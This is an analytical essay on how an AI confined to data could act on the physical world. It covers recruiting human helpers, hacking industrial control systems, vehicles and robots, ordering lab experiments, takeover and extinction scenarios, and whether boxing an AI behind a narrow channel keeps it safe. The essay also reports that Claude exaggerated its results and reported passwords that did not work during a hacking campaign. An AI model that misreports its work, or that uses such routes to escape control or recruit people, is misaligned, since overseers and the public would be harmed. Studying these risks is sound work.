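Some people grow fond of a chatbot without anyone trying to deceive them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and some described it as losing a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

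The users' attachment kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the model didn't have to recruit anyone, and few products could inspire such a campaign. But the protesters wanted something for themselves, they only had to complain or threaten to cancel a subscription, and OpenAI could still switch the model off in the end.

The number of attached users may be more important than the protests. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. An AI looking for helpers would need only a tiny fraction of them, and it could tell from their conversations whom to ask.

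Some users have already done unpaid work for a chatbot. Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, described many such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). The users, most of whom had been talking to GPT-4o, believed they had awakened a conscious being. They set up websites and discussion groups for it, campaigned for AI rights and posted text intended to bring out the same personality in other models. Almost none of this work was physical. Lopez relied on public posts, so it is unclear how much of the work the chatbots suggested.

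One chatbot user did take an extreme physical risk. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot encouraged him, but he had come up with the plan himself before he began talking to it, and he was not serving any aim of the chatbot's. He was also seriously mentally ill.

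### Who would keep a secret for an AI?

In Understanding AI, Lee accepts that an AI might trick some gullible people into sending it money or confidential information. But he doubts it could recruit co-conspirators, because he thinks people trust old friends and those who seem similar to themselves, and an AI would have no friends.

There is good evidence that asking in person helps. In *Ask in person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2017) had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a short survey, either face to face or by email. The requests made in person were 34 times as effective. For a small request like this, an AI could send many more emails. People can also come to trust someone strongly without meeting them. Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and many of the victims had never met the person they sent money to.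 People's attachment to GPT-4o also suggests that Lee was too quick to assume an AI would have no friends.

In his Nintil essay, Ricón assumes that an AI could manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist. He still expects it to achieve a lot at first by bribing people, impersonating them and hacking, though it would eventually need some way to give humans orders. Experiments so far are consistent with his assumption. AIs have beaten ordinary people at persuasion by a modest margin, and nobody has yet compared a current model with the best fraudsters.

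But the skill of a good con artist may be enough for many purposes, since an AI can run thousands of conversations at once. Suppose it asks a million strangers for secret, illegal help. If one in 10,000 agrees and one in 1,000 tells the police, it gets 100 helpers and 1,000 reports. Running more copies would increase both numbers in the same proportion, leaving ten reports for every helper. To improve that ratio, the AI would have to choose better people to ask, perhaps by starting with small legal favours, much as Russia's recruiters started with leaflets and graffiti.

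Reports to the police would hardly matter if the work is legal, because the police have no interest in a stranger who wants a photograph of a shop window. An AI can already pay people to do short jobs like this, and it can get small unpaid favours from people who like it or mistake it for a human. If a company signs the paperwork, it can also hire regular staff. Together these cover much of what a person working remotely would want to buy, and the main limit at the moment is that too few AIs are competent enough to make use of them.

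Lee's doubt still applies to projects that need several people to take serious risks for months. No group is publicly known to have done this for an AI. A well-funded person has an advantage because they can spend years getting to know somebody before asking for anything dangerous. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how many people end up talking with the same AI for years.

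## How much can be done through machines that take orders over a network?

Machines don't need wages or persuasion, so an AI that can send them commands avoids most of the trouble of dealing with people. But each machine does only the few things its makers built it to do, and its owner can usually disconnect it.

### How one number moves tonnes of water

A waterworks has to keep its tank full. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to an industrial controller, a small computer with no screen or keyboard. When the level falls below a set value, the controller starts the pump. Someone in the control room can raise that value from three metres to four by sending the controller a single number. The pump then lifts many tonnes of water, using electricity that the waterworks pays for.

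Controllers also open valves, change the speed of motors and operate breakers, the switches that can cut off part of a power grid. Many plants have a separate protection system that shuts equipment down when a reading looks dangerous. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides a plant into office computers, controllers and physical equipment. Access to the office computers isn't enough to break the equipment, because an attacker also has to reach the controllers and know what the equipment can't withstand.

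Some owners give an AI control on purpose. In 2018, Google let an AI system adjust the cooling in several of its data centres directly, after two years of only advising staff. The staff could take back control at any time. The energy used for cooling fell by about 30%.

### Three attacks that reached the physical world

For his 2023 article in Understanding AI, Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, to name the most important recent hacks of this kind. Middelsteadt named three from the previous 15 years:

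| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Several years | Probably about 1,000 broken centrifuges | Iran fitted spares, but may have lost two years |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 6 to 19 months | About 225,000 customers without electricity | Six hours for the power, over two months for remote control |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | About a week inside the company's network | A 5,500-mile fuel pipeline stopped | Five days to restart, longer for petrol stations to refill |

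The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline locked some of the company's business computers, including its billing system, and demanded a ransom. They never controlled the pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, of which US authorities later recovered roughly half. The criminals needed to know almost nothing about pipelines, because the company's own staff did the physical work.

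The attack on Ukraine's power grid was the first publicly acknowledged hack to cause power cuts, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three companies. Engineers travelled to the substations and restored power by hand. The grid suffered little damage, but the attackers had ruined the devices that connected it to the control rooms, so staff were still operating the substations manually two months later.

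Estimates of the preparation time differ. Idaho National Laboratory traces the preparation to deceptive emails sent in May 2014, 575 days before the attack. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* says the attackers began studying the control systems about six months beforehand. Both could be right, since attackers who get into a company's email still have much to learn about its substations.

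### Stuxnet's authors needed centrifuges of their own

Stuxnet, malicious software widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred the damage from inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 8,700 centrifuges in a few months. Stuxnet is a reasonable but uncertain explanation, because these centrifuges often broke anyway. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, though it stayed far below what the machines could in theory produce.

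Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years. He thought the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and leave the engineers baffled. Destroying every running centrifuge at once would have gained them little more, since Iran had about 4,000 running in mid-2010 and another 5,000 in stock.

Langner concluded from the software that its developers must have tested it on a working copy of part of the plant, filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave quite differently. According to Globes' *NY Times*, the New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had run such tests at its Dimona nuclear site, on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. Simulation alone would probably not have been enough.

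Stuxnet's creators also needed people inside Iran. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic and supplied crucial information about the plant. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, a later Dutch newspaper investigation named a Dutch engineer and said he had brought Stuxnet in on a water pump. Langner replied that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. Both reports involve a human agent at the site, though they disagree about who he was and how he helped.

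The same Dutch investigation put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion, though two security experts doubted that figure. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be $100 million, ten times what the well-funded person has. Jon Lindsay, a researcher on international conflict, concluded in 2013 that because such weapons are complex, attack is harder and defence more feasible than most people assume.

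Langner was more worried. He agreed that Stuxnet took a state's resources, but he said this was only because its creators wanted to damage one secret plant unnoticed. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, or failing fairly often, could choose from many poorly protected civilian sites. The Colonial attack, eight years later, didn't require uranium, a test site or a spy.

### Would a thousand times the damage still be a nuisance?

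Lee found Middelsteadt's list reassuring. He wrote that if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat". At 100 times the frequency, one attack of each type in 15 years would become nearly seven of each type a year.

The Ukrainian attack cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, a total of up to 1.35 million customer-hours. Attacks ten times as damaging, seven times a year, would total around 90 million. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American customers went without power for an average of 5.5 hours each in 2022, which comes to nearly 900 million customer-hours. Lee's multiplied attacks would add only about a tenth to the outages that storms and faults already cause in the United States.

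The result is very different for the pipeline. If "ten times more damaging" means ten times as long, each shutdown would last 50 days. With nearly seven shutdowns a year, a pipeline that supplies almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast would be shut for about 11 months out of every 12. Humanity would easily survive this, so Lee is right about existential risk, but the shutdowns would be more than a nuisance to people who need diesel.

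Multiplying in this way also leaves out the limited number of repair crews. Suppose the Ukrainian attackers had hit 500 substations instead of 50, with the same engineers having to visit them all. Ten times as many customers would have waited ten times as long on average, so the total loss would have been 100 times as great. This is a worst case, because an attack spread over many companies would have more crews repairing the damage. But an AI with many copies could attack many sites on the same afternoon, which a small group of human hackers would struggle to do.

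### What AI-run attacks have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded with a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

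According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in attacks with AI agents starting the following September. Criminals were combining cheap AI models with free software that security testers had written to probe clients' systems. The agents worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and were so noisy that defenders could easily detect them. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

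The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes largely automated campaigns around the world since at least October. The FBI used "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Another US agency said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure organisations.

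These campaigns hit "critical infrastructure", an official category that also includes government offices and police forces. The FBI describes intrusions that end with stolen data, and neither its warning nor the NCSC's mentions damaged machinery. So Lee's prediction that attacks would become more common is coming true, but the physical damage has not yet followed. That could change quickly. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransom attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The Colonial case showed that a ransom attack on office computers can be enough to stop the equipment.

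Hacking is probably where a data-only AI has its clearest advantage over a well-funded person. Most rich people can't break into a computer and would have to hire criminals, who might cheat them or talk to the police. If an AI has the skill, every copy of it does too. Hacking mostly yields secrets, money and disruption, and disruption such as cutting off someone's electricity is little help with a goal like building a hotel.

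### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

AI also helps defenders by finding flaws in software before attackers do. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI, Clubic reported that month. The share that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%, so around 1,400 flaws were exploited, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. British officials, however, said in early November that they had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery.

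A flaw that has been found can still do harm until the software's maintainers write a correction and every user installs it. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that 217 were listed as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix. Large companies can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft corrected more than 1,400 in October alone, according to Krebs on Security.

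Many users then don't install the corrections. The NCSC found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a correction. Industrial plants are slower still, because installing new software may mean stopping production. Langner notes that plant owners typically wait about ten years before they trust a new control technology. He adds that the worst weaknesses in controllers are intended features, which a manufacturer can't remove quickly.

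The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", since they own their systems and can change them. In one trial, the British government used AI to check its own networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. Where old industrial equipment is involved, attackers' advantage could last many years.

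### Air gaps and manual control

Middelsteadt recommended air gaps for safety-critical systems, with human workers in charge on site. Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. Albright and colleagues thought staff might have unknowingly carried it in on a removable drive. Langner argues that contractors are the usual weak point, since they bring their own laptops to many plants and often know little about security.

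An air gap is still worth having. It forces a data-only AI to find a person who will carry something inside, knowingly or not, and it keeps the AI from receiving replies. According to Langner, Stuxnet's developers couldn't adjust their software or call it off once it was running on the plant's controllers. They had to get everything right in advance, which is largely why they needed such thorough tests. An AI that receives no replies likewise loses much of its advantage over a fixed program.

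Manual control limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. Ukraine got its electricity back in six hours because staff knew how to work the substations' switches by hand. Companies that cut those staff to save money lose this protection. Lee suggested a similar override for self-driving cars, so that a passenger could take over the steering, but some robotaxis, such as Zoox's, have no steering wheel.

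### Cars, drones and robots

Lee wrote in 2023 that robots were too few and too crude to be much use to a hostile AI. There are more robots now. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million industrial robots at work in factories in 2024, about one for every 800 workers in the world. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses. Juniper Research estimated that 192 million vehicles had an internet connection in 2023 and expected 367 million by 2027. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024. Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were giving over half a million rides a week in November 2026.

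Far fewer of these machines would carry out whatever orders a remote sender gave. Most connected cars use their network connection for maps, emergency calls and software updates, and many factory robots are on private networks. Most of Ukraine's small drones are flown by a pilot a few kilometres away, and many fly only once.

| Machine | What control of it would give | What it would not give |
|---|---|---|
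| Connected car | Its location, and often the power to unlock it | A driver, in most models |
| Driverless taxi | Transport between two addresses | Anyone to load or unload it |
| Drone | A view from above, or delivery of a small load | Long flights, or repairs after a crash |
| Factory robot | The same few movements, very precisely | Different work without new tools and materials |

A manufacturer's update system offers much more power than any single machine. In December 2023 Tesla sent an update that changed the driver-assistance software in about two million American cars. An intruder with the same access could in principle disable a huge number of vehicles. Two security researchers demonstrated this kind of danger in 2015, when they took control of a moving Jeep from miles away. The journalist driving it had agreed to the test, and the manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

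Taking over a driverless taxi would be harder than it sounds, because Waymo's remote staff can respond to a car's requests for help and suggest a route, but the car's own software does the driving. An attacker might still cause trouble without steering the cars. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that the responses came late, and stationary taxis blocked the streets.

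The operator can also withdraw the whole fleet. After several Waymo cars drove into a motorway construction closure in November 2026, California barred them from its freeways and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. An operator would probably withdraw a hijacked fleet at least as quickly. For most purposes, an AI would do better to order taxis or couriers through a paid account, which it could keep using, because the owner of a stolen car might disconnect the car after one load.

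## Where does the need for experiments, factories and repair hold a data-only AI back?

A driverless taxi can deliver anything that a shop already sells. But some goals need an object that nobody has made before, such as a new medicine or a faster chip, and others need thousands of people to keep working for years. How much these needs hold back a data-only AI depends on whether its goal is to build, destroy or keep control of something.

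| Aim | Example | Physical work | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | The warehouse fire in London | A few men for one night | When the building has burned |
| Building | The first atomic bomb | Tens of thousands of people for years | When the bomb works |
| Holding power | Governing a large country | Millions of people | Never |

A well-funded person can afford to cause a good deal of destruction and to build some ordinary things, such as a small hotel. But $10 million does little to help someone hold power over anything larger than a company.

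### Szilard's letter

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Lee's example from Understanding AI, could not build an atomic bomb in a garage, so he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project followed, and Lee notes that it took six years and billions of dollars.

A letter can start an enormous physical project if the recipient wants the result and can pay for it. But the sender doesn't control how the result is used. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first publicly offering terms of surrender. About 70 scientists on the project signed it, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing.

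Lee thinks an AI with an idea for a weapon would be in Szilard's position, and would find it especially hard to get help while keeping control of the weapon. That seems right, but being able to act in person didn't give Szilard control either. He visited Einstein and worked alongside the people who built the bomb, and he still had no say in how Truman used it.

### Can thinking replace testing?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of WIRED magazine, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he points out that living cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on ageing take months or years no matter who designs them. He adds that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers choose what to try. But a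 simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and somebody has to check whether the missing part mattered.

In the comments under a later Understanding AI article, a reader imagined millions of tireless copies of an AI, each thinking hundreds of times faster than a person. Lee agreed that they could design a rocket much faster than human engineers, but said that somebody would still have to build and test it.

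The reply was that testing is just a shortcut for people without enough computing power to simulate everything. Lee answered that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and only a real test shows whether they simplified in the right places. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification, and then the simulated rocket differs from the one on the launch pad.

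His opponent brought up skyscrapers. Builders get even completely new designs right the first time, without a series of collapsing prototypes, because they rely on what others have already learned. If more data can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, why couldn't it reduce it to zero? Even if some tests were still necessary, a dangerous AI would only need them to be few and quick enough for it to outmanoeuvre people.

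Skyscrapers and the Saturn V moon rocket worked first time because people had tested the parts thoroughly, so they don't show that experiments are unnecessary. Engineers drill into the ground to test the soil for skyscrapers, and they put scale models of tall towers in wind tunnels. Before the Saturn V's first launch in 1967, engineers had run about 2,000 full-size tests just to stop its main engines from burning unstably.

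The point about needing fewer tests is much stronger, as some simple arithmetic shows. If D is the time that people would need for the design, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, n is the number of tests that have to follow one another and L is the length of each test, the project takes

D ÷ s + n × L.

Suppose the design would take people two years and 12 three-month tests must follow, one after another, so the whole project takes five years. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the design in about a week but still needs just over three years in total. If it also learns enough from past data to manage with three tests, it needs only a little over nine months. Thinking even faster would save it another week at most.

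Some tests don't depend on each other's results and can run at the same time, but then somebody has to pay for several rockets. SpaceX spent roughly $90 million developing its first small rocket, whose first three launches failed. Neither a data-only AI nor a person could have paid for that development with $10 million.

### Experiments by email

An AI without its own laboratory can buy experiments from contract laboratories. These laboratories make and test things from designs that customers send them, then send back the results as data.

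OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. An outside company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. RFdiffusion, a specialist design program, had a success rate of 19% when its creators first reported on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), though on a different set of targets.

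A low success rate matters less when a customer can order many designs in one batch. At a 10.9% success rate, an order of 20 designs has about a 90% chance of including at least one that works. But 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, and the hardest target had only one success. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, a customer would need nearly 150 designs to have the same chance with the hardest one.

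GPT-6.2 did not run the project. OpenAI chose the task and the laboratory, and specialist programs filled in the details of the proteins and picked out the most promising ones. Faisal also notes that a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a working medicine, and that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity. In April 2026 no drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). An AI can't simply order these trials, because they need volunteers, doctors and years of waiting.

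Automated laboratories shorten the wait for small experiments. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that an AI-guided robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 intended materials in 17 days, although other chemists disputed that any were new. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 tiny reactions in a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

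The need for experiments slows an AI but doesn't stop it. It would wait for contractors to send results, as a remote person would, and a well-funded person without a laboratory would use the same contractors. Being there in person would help mainly when an experiment goes wrong in a way that nobody thinks to write down.

### Factories that need other factories

Mass-producing a new product is often harder than testing it. Companies such as TSMC and Intel fill their chip factories with machines that only a few other firms can make. In Understanding AI, Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who explains that "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them." To make chips without any human help, an AI would have to replace all those layers.

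Callahan's *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction…* (2023) applies this argument to AI's own progress. Callahan argues that AI models have improved mainly by getting larger, so people must design and test new chips before each big improvement. That was reasonable in 2023 but looks weaker now, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November 2026, much too short a time to develop a new generation of chips.

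An AI could also buy or rent what people have made, just as a millionaire can buy a computer without building a chip factory. The AI would need its own factory only if it wanted something that people refuse to make, or if it wanted to manage without people altogether.

An AI that wants something that doesn't exist yet can wait for others to build it. Companies are already building more data centres and better robots for their own reasons. But waiting is risky for an AI because developers replace their models so often. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in a few months, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite its devoted users. A 40-year-old can usually count on living another ten years, but an AI with a ten-year plan would need somebody to keep the old model running, or a series of later models that happened to have the same goal.

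### Yudkowsky's mail-order argument

Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could avoid most of this industrial work by using biology. In a 2022 passage that Ricón quotes in the Nintil essay, he gives an argument with roughly four steps:

1. An AI with internet access sends designs to companies that make biological material to order.
2. It pays or persuades somebody, who doesn't know that the client is an AI, to combine what arrives.
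3. The result is a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced microscopic machines.
4. These machines copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone.

Yudkowsky offers this plan as a lower bound on what a very powerful intelligence could do, so showing that it would fail wouldn't show that every plan would.

Critics object most to the last two steps. The microscopic machines are a version of an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler popularized in 1986. Lee points out that a major scientific review in 2006 found that nobody could reliably predict whether the idea was feasible, and he saw no meaningful progress since. Even if the machines are possible, he expects that building the first ones will take many engineers and large laboratories, as the atomic bomb did.

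Ricón says the scenario will sound preposterous to many people. He also quotes Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, who complained in 2019 that such scenarios often involve a massive jump in a single system's abilities, and that it isn't clear why anyone should expect one.

The early steps are more ordinary, since companies make biological material to order and people do odd jobs for clients they never meet. However, many suppliers check both the customer and the order, and a helper might ask questions.

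Living cells show that microscopic factories that copy themselves are physically possible, but evolution took billions of years of trial and error to produce them. Yudkowsky's AI would have to design something very different and get it right after hardly any trials. Nine out of ten of GPT-6.2's designs failed at the far simpler job of attaching to another protein. A much more capable system might fail less often, but the argument includes no estimate of how much more capable it would have to be.

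### What RAND concluded about extinction

In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would try.

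They found that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They considered disease a plausible threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to kill everyone. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but producing them would take an industrial effort that the AI would have to hide from international monitors.

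According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society had collapsed. He thinks somebody could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident, so the team did not rule extinction out.

Under this very demanding standard, a disaster that killed half of humanity or permanently collapsed every government would count as a failure. The report is therefore good evidence that killing everyone would take a great deal of physical work, but much weaker evidence about how much harm an AI could do short of that.

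### Who would replace the broken servers?

Lee stressed the problem of keeping an AI running without people two years before RAND did. Large staffs constantly fix the electricity, phone networks and websites that look automatic to customers. In Understanding AI, he argues that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that depended on it.

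The processors would probably not be the first parts to fail. Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required much manual work. Faults in the processors or their memory caused about 220. Even if each of those faults had permanently destroyed a processor, only about 9% of the processors would have failed in a year at that rate, and half would still have worked after seven years.

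Electricity is a more urgent problem. Many data centres keep only a few days of diesel for their backup generators, and a power grid needs people to run its stations and repair its lines. An AI trying to survive without humans would need to replace the line crews long before it ran short of chips.

The need for experiments, factories and repair is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could get rid of people and carry on afterwards, but it does little to limit an AI that leaves people alone. Data centres pay technicians to replace broken parts, and the technicians don't have to approve of every program running there, or even know about it.

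The argument also assumes that the AI wants to keep running. In the Nintil essay, Ricón imagines an AI whose goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable. Such an AI might not care what happened to its servers once it had finished. But RAND's team would say it still has to keep running until then, because some people would survive the first attack.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots could eventually take over the repairs, though Lee wrote in 2023 that few if any robots could mend a power line or replace a failed server, and that robots themselves needed people to fix them. He thought robots might be doing a large share of the world's physical work in a few decades.

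They have become much more capable since then. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published a test of its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed 56% of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version not first trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour data completed only 9%.

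The scoring was strict. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as a failure. But Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores in other places. And a robot that succeeds at each chore 56% of the time has only about an 18% chance of completing all three.

Robots do better in factories, where the surroundings don't change. Salvador reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers around the work.

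Humanoid robots are still rare. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 shipped between July and September 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth. By comparison, the United States alone has more than 100,000 people who install and repair power lines.

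The number of humanoid robots is likely to grow quickly. Tesla has started making its Optimus robot and might ship it to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Lee's estimate of a few decades may be too long, but robots would have to become far more reliable before they could maintain a power grid, or one another, without people.

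Robots could be useful much sooner to a data-only AI that just wants some physical work done. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and offers remote help from human experts when a task is too hard for it. At that price, $10 million would buy 500 robots. Someone would still have to accept the delivery, unpack the robots and lift any that fell over.

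## How much influence is left when the channel is narrowed?

An AI can order a home robot only if it can reach a shop and pay. A developer worried about what an AI might do can take away its money, then its internet access, then its contact with the public, until only one person asks it questions and reads its short answers. Each step removes some of the ways the AI can cause physical effects, but it keeps some influence as long as anybody acts on its answers.

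### Twenty questions

An AI that may answer only yes or no sends one bit at a time. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one of

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Suppose a chemist has a numbered list of a million molecules and wants the one most likely to make a good glue. The chemist asks the AI whether it is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. After 20 answers, only one molecule is left to make. Testing them all at one a day would have taken more than 2,700 years, so the answers are very useful if they are honest.

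The AI can only get the chemist to make molecules that are on the list and that the chemist is willing to make. But if one of them gives off a poisonous gas and the chemist doesn't know it, a dishonest AI can direct the chemist to it. Someone choosing at random would pick that molecule about once in a million tries.

A writer in the forum thread *AI box question*, who believed that a superintelligence could talk a person into anything, proposed restricting the AI to a short list of replies, such as "Yes", "No", "Maybe", "IDK", "The first option" and "The second option". With six possible replies, eight answers can distinguish almost 1.7 million outcomes. A patient questioner could get whole sentences from yes/no answers alone, because five answers identify one of 32 characters. An instruction of 200 characters would take 1,000 answers, or about 83 minutes at five seconds each. Limiting the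 number of questions therefore restricts the AI more than limiting its vocabulary.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how much depends on each answer. If an engineer asks whether a dam is safe to fill, one wrong answer could matter more than all 20 of the chemist's.

One person in the thread couldn't see how anyone would save the world with such restricted access, and added that developers need far more than a few answers just to debug a system. That objection is fair for goals that ambitious, but a yes/no channel can be quite valuable for more modest ones, such as helping a hospital decide which of 10,000 X-rays a doctor should look at first.

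### Alice's arms and legs

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a wider channel in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to get miraculous new technology. If no human could have invented that technology, they argue, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things whose purpose she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will then be acting in the physical world through her.

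Alice may follow the instructions because she wants the result, even if she is impossible to manipulate. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably manipulate any guard, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

The argument implies a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If developers buried the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, the AI would be safe but useless. To benefit more from its advice, they have to act on more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who let an AI affect the world enough to be useful lose the safety that isolation provided.

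I think that conclusion is too sweeping, because some very useful answers are easy to check.

| What Alice asks for | How she can check the answer | What a dishonest AI could get past her |
|---|---|---|
| The place where a water main is leaking | Dig there | A wasted afternoon |
| A proof of a theorem | Run a proof-checking program | Very little |
| Payroll software | Test it and have a programmer read it | A well-hidden flaw |
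| A new medicine | Years of trials | Harm that appears after the trials end |
| A ten-year plan for a company | Wait ten years | Almost anything |

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like checking a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong motive to trick you. That seems right for the medicine and the ten-year plan, if the AI is that far ahead of everyone who might check its work. It is much less convincing for the proof, because the checking program doesn't need to be as clever as the proof's author.

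Unlike a real arm, Alice can also stop. People often follow instructions they don't understand, such as when they take a pill, and they are reasonably safe because somebody else has tested it. Alice could ask an outside laboratory to test each step, though this would slow the project. Testing each step would not protect her against steps that look harmless separately and do damage only in combination.

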